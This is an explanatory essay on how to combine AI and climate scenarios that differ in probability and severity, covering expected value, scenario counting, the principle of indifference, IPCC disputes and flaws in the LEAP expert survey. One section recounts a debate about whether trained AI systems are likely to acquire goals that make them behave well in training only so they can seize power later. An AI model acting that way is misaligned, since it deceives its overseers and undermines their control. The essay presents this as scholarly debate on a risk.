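# How to combine AI scenarios that differ greatly in probability and severity

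## What is a set of AI scenarios, and what can forecasters ask of it?

An AI scenario describes one way artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years and change the economy, politics or daily life. Authors usually publish a scenario set, a group of futures presented together as the possibilities to consider. One future in the set may resemble the arrival of the internet, with modest gains in output and little disruption. Another may involve mass unemployment among office workers, and another the loss of human control over AI systems. Companies, think tanks, academic economists and governments have all published such sets.

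Most readers want a single conclusion from the set, such as whether the outlook is good or bad, whether powerful AI will arrive sooner or later than they had assumed, or how much harm to expect. Drawing one conclusion from several futures requires choosing a rule for combining them. The choice matters a great deal when the futures differ widely in probability and in how good or bad they would be. Two people who accept the same scenarios and probabilities can still disagree about whether the outlook is good if they use different rules.

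### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a future, while a forecast attaches a probability to one. Climate scientists have distinguished the two for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, asks only that a scenario be coherent and plausible, and the IPCC (2007) described scenarios as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods". In the IPCC's usage, a description of the future becomes a forecast when someone labels it the most likely one. Sets of scenarios with probabilities attached don't fit neatly into either category, and the IPCC's *Definitions and Role of Scenarios* mentions an argument that they need their own name.

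A probability here is a number between 0% and 100% that expresses how strongly a forecaster expects something to happen. A good forecaster's probabilities match how often events actually occur, so about one in five of the events they give 20% should happen. Vividness tends to mislead people about probability. Each extra detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told, because one more thing has to happen. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full.

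There are good reasons to write scenarios without probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, notes that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. It recommends the same approach for AI, with planners choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to cope with, particularly those for which nobody has prepared. Planners who follow this sensible advice deliberately favour bad futures, so the mix of good and bad futures in their set reflects what they need to rehearse.

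Sarma and colleagues also criticize bare probabilities, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. They prefer conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of an outcome on the assumption that a given scenario comes true. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. The median economist in the survey expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the five years to 2030, all things considered, and by 3.3% a year on the assumption of rapid AI progress. It would be a mistake to quote the 3.3% as economists' overall forecast, because it applies only if AI progress is rapid.

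### Which sets can be averaged

A weighted average over a scenario set makes sense only if exactly one of the scenarios must come true. A set with that property is called a partition, and its probabilities add up to 100%.

A set of scenarios can lose this property through overlap. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to a large AI-enabled cyberattack and 30% to mass unemployment. Both could happen in the same decade. If the chance of both is 10%, the chance of at least one is 50%, but adding the two numbers gives 60%. The forecaster can fix this by redefining the scenarios as attack only, unemployment only, both, and neither.

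Gaps cause errors that are harder to see. If the scenarios cover only 70% of the probability, an author who scales them up to 100% is assuming, probably without noticing, that the missing 30% is on average like the rest. Adding a residual "none of the above" scenario with its own probability avoids this assumption. That scenario is uncomfortable to write because someone has to estimate how good or bad "something else" would be.

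Karger and colleagues avoid both problems in their survey, which describes slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Real progress won't match any of the descriptions exactly, and may be fast in software but slow in robotics. The researchers therefore asked respondents how likely a panel of experts would be to pick each description as the best overall match. This makes the scenarios a partition, because every possible outcome in 2030 is assigned to exactly one of them. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

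With a partition in hand, the conditional forecasts combine into an overall one:

overall forecast = P(slow) × forecast if slow + P(moderate) × forecast if moderate + P(rapid) × forecast if rapid

The formula is exact for averages but not for medians. Karger and colleagues had asked for medians, so they used it only as a rough check on whether each person's answers were consistent. They also applied a stricter test, which required an overall forecast to lie between the lowest and highest conditional forecasts. Someone who expects growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three scenarios cannot consistently expect 5% overall. The researchers wrote to the experts who had broken this rule and, if an expert didn't change their answers, dropped that expert's forecasts for the outcome in question.

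### Sets without probabilities

Many published AI scenarios do not permit this arithmetic, and their authors did not mean them to. The think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote five, for policymakers who want to test a policy against a range of futures. As CFG's *The future of AI* describes them, they differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and in whether one actor or many control the technology:

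- Plateau: AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow, useful applications.
- Big AI: a few companies dominate with capable AI agents.
- Diplomacy: governments cooperate after a serious incident.
- Arms Race: the United States and China back rival national projects.
- Take-off: AI automates AI research and capabilities grow explosively.

Each scenario has two endings, which makes ten futures in all.

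CFG's five scenarios are not a partition, because they leave out at least one plausible future. The team began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold and whether at least 20 countries and regions sign a binding safety agreement. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded the combinations that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into the five scenarios. One discarded combination has powerful models that anyone can download and no large-scale misuse of them. CFG considered it plausible but left it out because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay small. The probabilities of the five scenarios should therefore add up to less than 100%, with a residual scenario to cover the remainder. The team considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it.

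The scenarios include figures for what happens in each one. For example, the largest AI training runs initially grow by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off. These figures don't indicate which scenario is more likely.

AI 2027, a single detailed story with alternative endings, is at the far end of the range. Its authors offer $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page.

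### What the Anthropic Institute's scenarios can and cannot tell a reader

The most elaborate recent set of scenarios is economic. In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). It models the US economy up to 2030 under three sets of assumptions about how much work AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much faster it makes the work, and how easily displaced workers find other jobs. In the extreme scenario, AI could be used for half of all tasks in the economy and firms use it for 60% of that work, or 30% of all tasks. The share is 12% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the modest one.

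| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Wages in office and professional jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Workers' share of national income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

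A reader can take each column as the model's forecast of the economy if AI spreads that far and works that well. Even these conditional forecasts are less precise than the decimals suggest. When Korinek and colleagues assumed that investors add capital much less readily, the extreme scenario's GDP gain fell from 32% to 21%, and a 9.7% gain in the average wage became a 9.2% loss.

The paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios in the table and concludes only that none of the three can be ruled out. The substantial scenario is not necessarily the most likely just because it is in the middle. The average of the three GDP effects, 14.1%, is a meaningful estimate only if the scenarios are equally likely and no other outcome is possible. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that the economists who read a draft disagreed about how seriously to take the two ends of the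 range. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated the data.

The team surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, and Anthropic reports that about 10% of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario. This figure is the share of people who hold those views, not the probability of the scenario. If every adult in the country thought the extreme scenario had a 10% chance, but each gave a milder outcome as their best guess, the share would be zero.

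GDP rises in all three columns, but their agreement is weak evidence that AI will make the country richer. The columns come from one model with the same mechanics, and they exclude catastrophic risks, recessions and financial turmoil, which are the most likely ways for output to fall. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) adds that they also omit political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres or a demand to pause AI development. Peter McCrory, one of the economists, told Axios that part of the scenarios' value lies in planning, and that people have some agency over which future happens.

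### One invented example, four answers

Ways of combining scenarios are easier to compare when the set is a partition and every scenario has a numerical probability and severity. Severity is how good or bad a scenario would be, measured in a stated unit such as deaths, dollars or welfare. The choice of unit can change how scenarios rank. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario is the best of its three by GDP, by far the worst by unemployment, and narrowly the worst by total labour income.

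The scenarios and numbers in the following example are invented. Severity is measured in points of welfare, where zero stands for a world without further AI progress. Exactly one of the five scenarios must come true.

| Scenario | Probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Slow gains | 45% | +2 |
| Rapid gains | 35% | +10 |
| Job disruption | 12% | −5 |
| Serious cyber harm | 6% | −20 |
| Catastrophe | 2% | −1,000 |

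A forecaster may want only a directional judgement from this table, such as better or worse, or sooner or later. Such judgements can be more reliable than the numerical estimates behind them. Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, yet both had moved earlier since the previous year's survey. A forecaster who wants a single number usually uses the expected value, which is the sum of probability times severity over all scenarios.

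Here are four answers to the question of whether the outlook in the table is good or bad.

Counting ignores both columns of numbers except for the signs. Three of the five scenarios are bad, so the outlook is bad.

Probability weighting adds up the probabilities of the good scenarios and of the bad ones. Slow gains and rapid gains total 45% + 35% = 80%, so the outlook is good by this method.

The five severities add up to −1,013. Their unweighted average is −202.6, so the outlook is terrible.

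The expected value is the sum of each severity multiplied by its probability: 0.9 + 3.5 − 0.6 − 1.2 − 20 = −17.4. The outlook is bad, but the expected value is less than a tenth of the unweighted average in magnitude.

None of the four contains an arithmetical mistake.

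## What does counting scenarios show?

In the invented example, three scenarios are bad and two are good, so counting them suggests a bad outlook. Counting is reliable if the scenarios are about equally likely and matter about equally, but otherwise it is right only by luck.

Counting scenarios amounts to replacing each product of probability and severity in the expected value with +1 or −1. The count and the expected value must have the same sign if the products are all the same size, even if the probabilities and severities differ, since a rarer scenario can be more severe. In the example, the catastrophe's product is about 33 times the size of the one for job disruption. Checking this condition requires estimates of the probabilities and severities, and anyone who has those can calculate the expected value instead of counting.

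If every scenario in a set is good and the set covers every possibility, the outlook is good whatever the probabilities are. The Anthropic Institute's table doesn't cover every possibility, so its three scenarios with growing economies prove little.

### Merging and splitting scenarios

Suppose an editor shortens the list of five scenarios by merging job disruption and serious cyber harm into one called "recoverable harm". That leaves two good scenarios and two bad ones. Another editor keeps the harms separate but splits rapid gains into three scenarios, according to whether medicine, software or robotics leads the gains. That makes four good scenarios and three bad ones. Bad scenarios no longer outnumber good ones in either list, though neither editor has learned anything new about AI.

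Neither edit changes the expected value. Recoverable harm has a probability of 12% + 6% = 18%. Its severity is the average of the two original severities, weighted by their probabilities: (12 × −5 + 6 × −20) / 18 = −10. It contributes 18% × −10 = −1.8, the same as the two original harms combined. The three kinds of rapid gains also contribute a total of 3.5, as long as their probabilities add up to 35% and their severities, weighted the same way, average +10.

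| Version of the set | Good against bad | Total probability of good scenarios | Unweighted average severity | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five scenarios | 2 to 3 | 80% | −202.6 | −17.4 |
| Job disruption and cyber harm merged | 2 to 2 | 80% | −249.5 | −17.4 |
| Rapid gains split into three | 4 to 3 | 80% | −141.9 | −17.4 |
| Rapid gains and catastrophe merged | 1 to 3 | 45% | −16.9 | −17.4 |

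The last row shows that probability weighting can also depend on the partition. An author might reasonably group rapid gains and catastrophe as "transformative AI", since both require very capable systems. The merged scenario has a probability of 37% and an average severity of −44.6, so it counts as bad, and the total probability of good scenarios drops from 80% to 45%. Merging scenarios doesn't affect this total if they are all good or all bad, but it can if some are good and others bad.

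The number of scenarios in a published set can depend heavily on what a reader counts as one scenario. CFG's set contains five scenarios, or ten if a reader counts each one's two endings separately.

The expected value stays the same only if the probabilities remain consistent when the list changes, and people's probabilities often don't. *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments* (Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai, 2005) cites work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, who found that people tend to judge an event more likely when it is broken into parts. A forecaster who gives rapid gains 35% might give 15% to each of the three versions, or 45% in total. The paper also cites evidence that people underestimate the probability of catch-all categories, so they may give residual scenarios too little weight.

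### The principle of indifference

The usual defence of equal weights is the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get the same probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The rule works well for a die, because the six faces are physically alike and everyone agrees that there are six.

Scenarios have no such natural unit. John Maynard Keynes, who gave the principle its name, illustrated the difficulty in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) with a book of unknown colour. Someone who knows nothing about the book might say it is as likely to be red as not, which gives red a probability of one half. The same reasoning gives black and blue a probability of one half each. These three probabilities add up to 150%, which is impossible because the colours exclude one another.

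The same thing happens with AI. A person who divides the future into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" and applies the principle gets a 50% chance of catastrophe. If that person starts from the five scenarios in the example, the answer is 20%. Someone who knows nothing about the future has no reason to choose one list over the other.

### The climate scenario dispute

Climate scientists have argued about this problem in public. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century, which six modelling teams had developed from four storylines about society, the economy and technology. It described all 40 as equally valid, gave none of them a probability, and warned that a scenario's position among the others was no guide to its likelihood. The writing team had agreed that there could be no "best guess", because the future is inherently unpredictable and people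 would disagree about which storyline was more likely. The IPCC explained that the team chose four storylines partly because an even number leaves none of them in the middle.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that users who received a list without probabilities would treat the scenarios as equally likely. He wanted the experts to estimate the probabilities themselves, because judging how dangerous climate change is requires some idea of how likely the worst outcomes are. Two months later, two of the experts behind the scenarios, Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001), argued in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than try to guess which is most likely. In their view, probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments, and researchers cannot repeat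 a century of social and economic history.

Schneider's prediction about users came true two weeks after the reply appeared. On 20 July 2001, Wigley and Raper published *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, which assigned probabilities to the IPCC's range of 1.4°C to 5.8°C for warming between 1990 and 2100. They quoted the IPCC's statement that no scenario was the most likely, and on that basis assumed that the 35 scenarios they used were equally likely. They combined the scenarios with ranges for four other uncertain quantities, such as how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide, in 109,375 runs of a simple climate model. They concluded that without climate policies there was a 90% chance of warming between 1.7°C and 4.9°C, and a 0.6% chance of more than 5.8°C.

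Those percentages depend in part on how many scenarios the modelling teams happened to write at each level of emissions. The IPCC sorted its scenarios into six groups, but three of them belong to a single storyline, A1, which it divided by type of energy technology. Weighting the four storylines equally gives A1 a probability of 25%, while weighting the six groups equally gives it 50%. Wigley and Raper recognised that their assumption needed more investigation. For example, some of the high-emission scenarios implied very high levels of ozone pollution, and measures against that pollution would also reduce warming.

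Schneider had the stronger argument about how people would use the scenarios, but that doesn't make experts' probabilities reliable. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, warned that these probabilities may be inaccurate and that officials tend to believe whichever expert estimates fit their own values and priorities. They preferred to look for policies that perform well across many scenarios, although the number of scenarios in which a policy works would again depend on who chose the scenarios.

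*How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2025) reports that climate scenarios still almost never come with probabilities, and derives some in two ways. One method starts from the carbon taxes that economists recommend and adjusts for how far governments have fallen short of them. The other, the maximum-entropy method, refines the principle of indifference by spreading probability as evenly as the known constraints allow. These constraints include today's carbon prices and a ceiling on spending, since the world is very unlikely to spend a larger share of its income on cutting emissions than it now spends on health care. Both methods put the chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C in 2100 at a few per cent at most, and the chance of exceeding 3°C at around 35–40%. Giving equal probability to each of five scenarios, one of them a 1.5°C scenario, would put the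 chance of 1.5°C at 20%.

### Weighting large collections of scenarios

Later IPCC reports drew on much larger collections and summarised them with medians. A median is a form of counting, because half of the scenarios lie on either side of it. It therefore depends on who submitted scenarios and how many they sent. Nappo, in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (2026), explains that the IPCC accepts any scenario that passes basic checks and sets no limit on the number from each model. This means the IPCC does not have to decide whose scenarios to include, which would be awkward for a body that has to stay neutral on policy.

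Modellers submitted scenarios from more than 50 models for the IPCC's sixth assessment, but four of the models produced two thirds of them, according to *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations*, a research summary from the Norwegian climate institute CICERO. One model, REMIND, supplied 42% of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C. Its scenarios tend to cut emissions more slowly in the near term than those from other models. Across all the models, the median 1.5°C scenario cuts greenhouse gas emissions by 43% between 2019 and 2030, a figure that governments used in their 2022 climate agreement at Sharm el-Sheikh. Without REMIND's scenarios, the median cut is 50%.

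The median year in which emissions reach net zero also depends on which models and studies the researchers include. It moves from 2098 to 2084 when they leave out the study that contributed the most scenarios, many of which are designed not to reach net zero before 2100. Leaving out certain other models or studies pushes the date past 2100.

In *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings*, the paper behind CICERO's summary, Sognnæs and Peters (2025) found that giving every model, or every study, the same total weight doesn't straightforwardly solve the problem. Weighting by model and weighting by study are two more ways of dividing up the same collection of scenarios, and there is no neutral reason to prefer either.

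Beath, Smith and colleagues, in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (2026), take a more flexible approach. They give each scenario a weight of

weight = relevance × quality / similarity

Relevance and quality run from 0 to 1. The similarity term is at least 1 and larger for scenarios that closely resemble others in the collection, so near-copies count for less. The researchers measure resemblance by comparing variables such as emissions, economic output, carbon prices and energy sources. When they corrected for similarity alone, the median net-zero year for the 97 scenarios in the 1.5°C category moved from 2098 to 2088, but many other results hardly changed.

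These weights correct for duplication, but they aren't probabilities. A far-fetched scenario can gain weight because nothing else in the collection is like it, and Beath and colleagues worry that modellers might have an incentive to produce scenarios at the edge of realism. The weights also can't make up for futures that nobody has modelled. The method leaves many choices to the user, so people could pick weights that suit a story they already want to tell, unless they have to report and justify their choices.

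The choice of scenarios affects apparent uncertainty as well as averages. *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (2022) estimates how much of the uncertainty about extreme weather comes from future emissions. The researchers used four emissions scenarios that were not chosen for their likelihood, two of them at the fringes of what is likely. They note that adding more intermediate scenarios would probably shrink the estimate. The future would then look more certain only because the set of scenarios had changed.

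### When equal weights work well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made a serious case for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He compared two ways of combining several pieces of information, such as test scores and grades, into one prediction. The standard way is to estimate the best weight for each piece from past cases. The simpler way is to put every piece on a common scale, decide only whether it counts for or against, and add them up.

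Equal weights often predicted better than estimated weights. In predictions of how professors would later rate 111 graduate students, equal weights had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual ratings, compared with 0.38 for estimated weights applied to students outside the sample used to estimate them. Estimated weights were better at distinguishing two types of psychiatric illness, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.34, but there the researchers had data on 861 patients.

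Economists have found much the same when they combine forecasts. In *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (2004), James Stock and Mark Watson reported that simple averages of many forecasts were often more accurate than averages with carefully estimated weights. They called this the forecast combination puzzle.

A small calculation explains most of the puzzle. Take two forecasts whose errors are unrelated, and let A and B be the variances of those errors, which measure how far off each forecast tends to be. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is w²A + (1 − w)²B. The best weight for the first forecast is B / (A + B). Any other weight adds

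extra error variance = (A + B) × (w − best weight)²

If forecasts A and B have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weight on A is 0.6, and a simple average, which uses 0.5, is off by only 0.1. Estimating the weight from past data helps only if the estimate is typically closer than that, which requires a long record. If B's variance is 100 instead, the best weight on A is 0.99 and the simple average is off by 0.49. Its error variance is then about 25 times that of the best combination, and even a crude estimate of the weight would improve on it.

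Climate modellers often average their models with equal weights, which *From Many to One* (2021) describes as "one vote per model". Weather forecasters can set better weights because they have plentiful observations, but people who combine AI scenarios have no similar record. This would be a good argument for counting scenarios if they mattered about equally.

In most AI scenario sets, the scenarios are not similar in severity. The catastrophe in the invented example is 100 times as severe as the rapid gains are good. Suppose the forecaster has overestimated it, and its true severity is −200 instead of −1,000. The expected value is then −1.4 instead of −17.4, but a count that gives the catastrophe the same weight as the rapid gains would still understate its relative severity twentyfold. Counting scenarios discards the scores as well as the differences in weight. Dawes' models avoided this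 mistake because they gave equal weight to each type of information but kept the actual scores, so a very low test score lowered the prediction more than a slightly low one.

Some guides to scenario planning recommend writing scenarios that are roughly equal in probability, or at least differ by less than a factor of ten. Following this advice makes counting more sensible. In the example, an author could split slow gains into two scenarios of 22.5% each, split rapid gains into two of 17.5% each, and merge all the harms into one scenario of 20%. Four of the five scenarios are then good, which matches the 80% from probability weighting.

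Doing this requires probability estimates, though, so the method no longer avoids them. It also hides the worst outcome, a catastrophe with a 2% chance that no longer has its own scenario. That catastrophe accounts for nearly all of the merged harm's average severity of −109, but the merged harm still counts only once.

### Vote counting in research reviews

Scientists used to make a similar mistake when they summarised research. To find out whether a treatment worked, reviewers sorted studies by whether they showed a statistically significant benefit, significant harm or neither, and went with the largest group. Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed in *Vote-Counting Methods in Research Synthesis* (1980) that this method can become less reliable as studies accumulate.

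Suppose a treatment works, but each study is so small that it has only a 30% chance of producing a significant result. Reviewers who conclude that the treatment works only if most studies are significant will detect the benefit 16% of the time with five studies, 5% with 15 and less than 2% with 25. Adding studies makes the reviewers more likely to be wrong because the share of significant results tends toward 30%. Reviewers now usually average the measured effect across studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

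Adding scenarios to a set helps no more than adding studies, and may help less, because each study contains at least some evidence about whether the treatment works. A new scenario can draw attention to a possibility that people had overlooked, but writing it provides little evidence that it will happen.

### Counting arguments for AI doom

A long-running dispute about AI risk involves the same problem, but with possible goals instead of scenarios. Many different goals could lead an AI system to behave well in training, including some that would make it do so only to gain power later. According to the counting argument, goals of this kind vastly outnumber the ones the developers intended, so without a specific reason to expect otherwise, the system will probably end up with a goal of this kind.

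Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that, by a parallel argument, trained neural networks should almost always fail on new examples, because far more mathematical functions fit the training examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both. In practice, trained networks often do well on new examples. Belrose and Pope traced the error to the principle of indifference.

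Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that they had counted the wrong things. Hubinger thinks the count should cover the programs or parameter settings that a network might arrive at, and that simple patterns take up a much larger share of those. This kind of count is compatible with networks doing well on new examples, so their success doesn't refute every counting argument. Hubinger concedes that the answer depends on what one counts.

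A puzzle that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889 shows how much this can matter. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a straight line is drawn across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on which set of possibilities is treated evenly. It is one third if "at random" means choosing the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, one half if it means choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and one quarter if it means choosing the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

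Defenders of the counting argument can answer that the choice of space matters less for AI, because goals compatible with human survival make up a tiny part of almost any space not designed to favour them. This is a reasonable point, and it puts some burden of proof on those who expect safe goals by default. But training is a selection process, and selection can reliably produce things that are rare among the possibilities. Only a minute fraction of possible DNA sequences would produce an animal with legs, yet evolution has produced many legged animals. How likely a trained AI system is to have dangerous goals depends mostly on what its training selects for, which researchers have to investigate by studying training and the systems it produces.

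## How are probabilities for scenarios obtained and pooled?

The invented example gives catastrophe a probability of 2%. In a real scenario set, a figure like that has to come from judgement, because there are no past AI transitions from which to calculate it. Researchers usually elicit probabilities from experts or experienced forecasters, then pool the answers into one figure. Either step can change the result by a factor of ten or more, even if nobody's beliefs about AI change.

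### Asking for a probability

A stated probability can be read as a betting price. A risk-neutral person who gives an event a 20% chance should be indifferent between $20 for certain and a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens.

Researchers can also encourage honest answers by scoring them. A common rule gives each forecast a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports r, the expected penalty is

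p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster controls only r, and the penalty is smallest when r equals p, so honesty is the best policy.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses questions of this kind in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys that began in June 2025. The panel includes more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company staff. It also includes 60 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and about 1,400 members of the public.

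In one early survey, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The squared penalty for a forecast of 60% is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 81% the penalty is 0.04 or 0.66, and for 30% it is 0.49 or 0.09. Penalties from a single event are weak evidence about who forecasts well, but penalties from a few hundred events would be informative.

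Forecasts about scenarios are harder to score than forecasts about theorems. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using the descriptions that later appeared in the economics survey by Karger and colleagues. Because people may well disagree in 2030 about which description fits best, the institute made the question scorable by asking panelists to predict how the panel itself would vote.

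### Vote shares and probabilities

The experts predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of AI progress. Their average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's launch announcement and the first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), both reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

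A predicted vote share is not a probability. Take an expert who thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 80% of panelists to recognise it. If it doesn't, the expert expects 10% of them to choose "rapid" anyway. This expert could reasonably give any of three numbers:

- The probability of rapid progress is 20%.
- The average vote share for "rapid" is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%.
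- The most likely vote share is 10%.

The answer that scores best is the average share, 24%, under a squared penalty, but the median share, 10%, under a penalty proportional to the size of the error. LEAP used the squared penalty, according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer titotal. But the question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and titotal doubted that many respondents worked out which answer would score best.

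The same vote share can also come from different beliefs. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will mistake it for rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that none of them do. Both should answer 23%, although the first expert's probability of rapid progress is 0% and the second's is 23%.

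Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in November 2025 in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* and compared it to an election forecast. A prediction that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The chance could easily be 80% or 90%.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended the use of probabilities because the method treats the panel's future verdict as a stand-in for the truth. Ezra Karger, who also worked on LEAP, argued that asking about the panel helps separate a stubborn person's own opinion from what their colleagues will conclude. But one number can't separate the two, as titotal replied. A forecaster who expects a split vote might think that progress really is hard to assess, or that the panelists are bad judges.

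By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). In the corrected sentence, the average expert predicts that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but the survey still provides no probabilities for the scenarios because it never asked for them. It is also unclear which question respondents thought they were answering, since at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. The problem affects only one of 18 questions, and titotal accepted that it doesn't overturn the report's other findings.

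The institute's economics survey came closer to the quantity that readers want. Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, and checked that each person's three probabilities added up to 100%. These are real probabilities, but they are for the panel's choice, which can be wrong. In an example from titotal, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

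Karger and colleagues told respondents to allow for disagreement among the panel and uncertainty about AI. They also showed respondents LEAP's preliminary vote shares, including 22.3% for rapid progress, before the respondents answered. The shares may have been useful information, but showing them means the two surveys are not independent.

A more recent LEAP question avoids the confusion by setting a threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The answer is a probability because the question has a yes-or-no outcome. The simplest improvement for scenarios is titotal's suggestion of asking for each scenario's probability directly, and adding separate questions about the panel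 for scoring.

### A scenario's label can cover more than its description

As in the economics survey, the words "best matching" mean that exactly one of the three LEAP scenarios applies to any outcome, but also that each scenario covers outcomes far from its description. For example, the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, yet it would still have been the best match if AI had stopped improving in 2025. A high probability for the slow scenario is therefore not evidence that experts expect dishwasher robots by 2030.

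Bouchard mainly objected that the slowest scenario was already ambitious and that respondents could not choose "none of these". If the slow case includes household robots and AI that can do half of day-long freelance software jobs, respondents might treat these as a minimum. Bouchard noted that users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

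Murphy replied that the panelists could understand "best matching", and that some had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already arrived. More scenarios would also lengthen an already long survey, and tired respondents give worse answers. But Murphy agreed that the results should always mention the "best matching" condition. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, thought most of the slow scenario was close to what AI could do in 2025, but conceded that the question could have included an option for progress that falls short of all three scenarios.

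Events have supported Murphy and Tereick on software. The evaluation organisation METR tests models mostly on software tasks, and by November 2026 it was reporting that the best public models complete half of the tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours. Bouchard was still right that the survey lacked an option. Respondents who expected stagnation in 2025 had no way to say so, and readers could not distinguish them from respondents who expected the slow scenario as written.

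### Missing scenarios, detailed stories and long lists

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein measured how far people underestimate catch-all categories, using a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with several major causes removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%.

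A scenario set with a residual scenario can go wrong in the same way. Deleting serious cyber harm from the invented example should move its 6% to "none of the above", but forecasters who see only the shorter list will probably give much of it to the remaining scenarios. It helps to ask them for the residual probability first and to have them name a few things it might contain.

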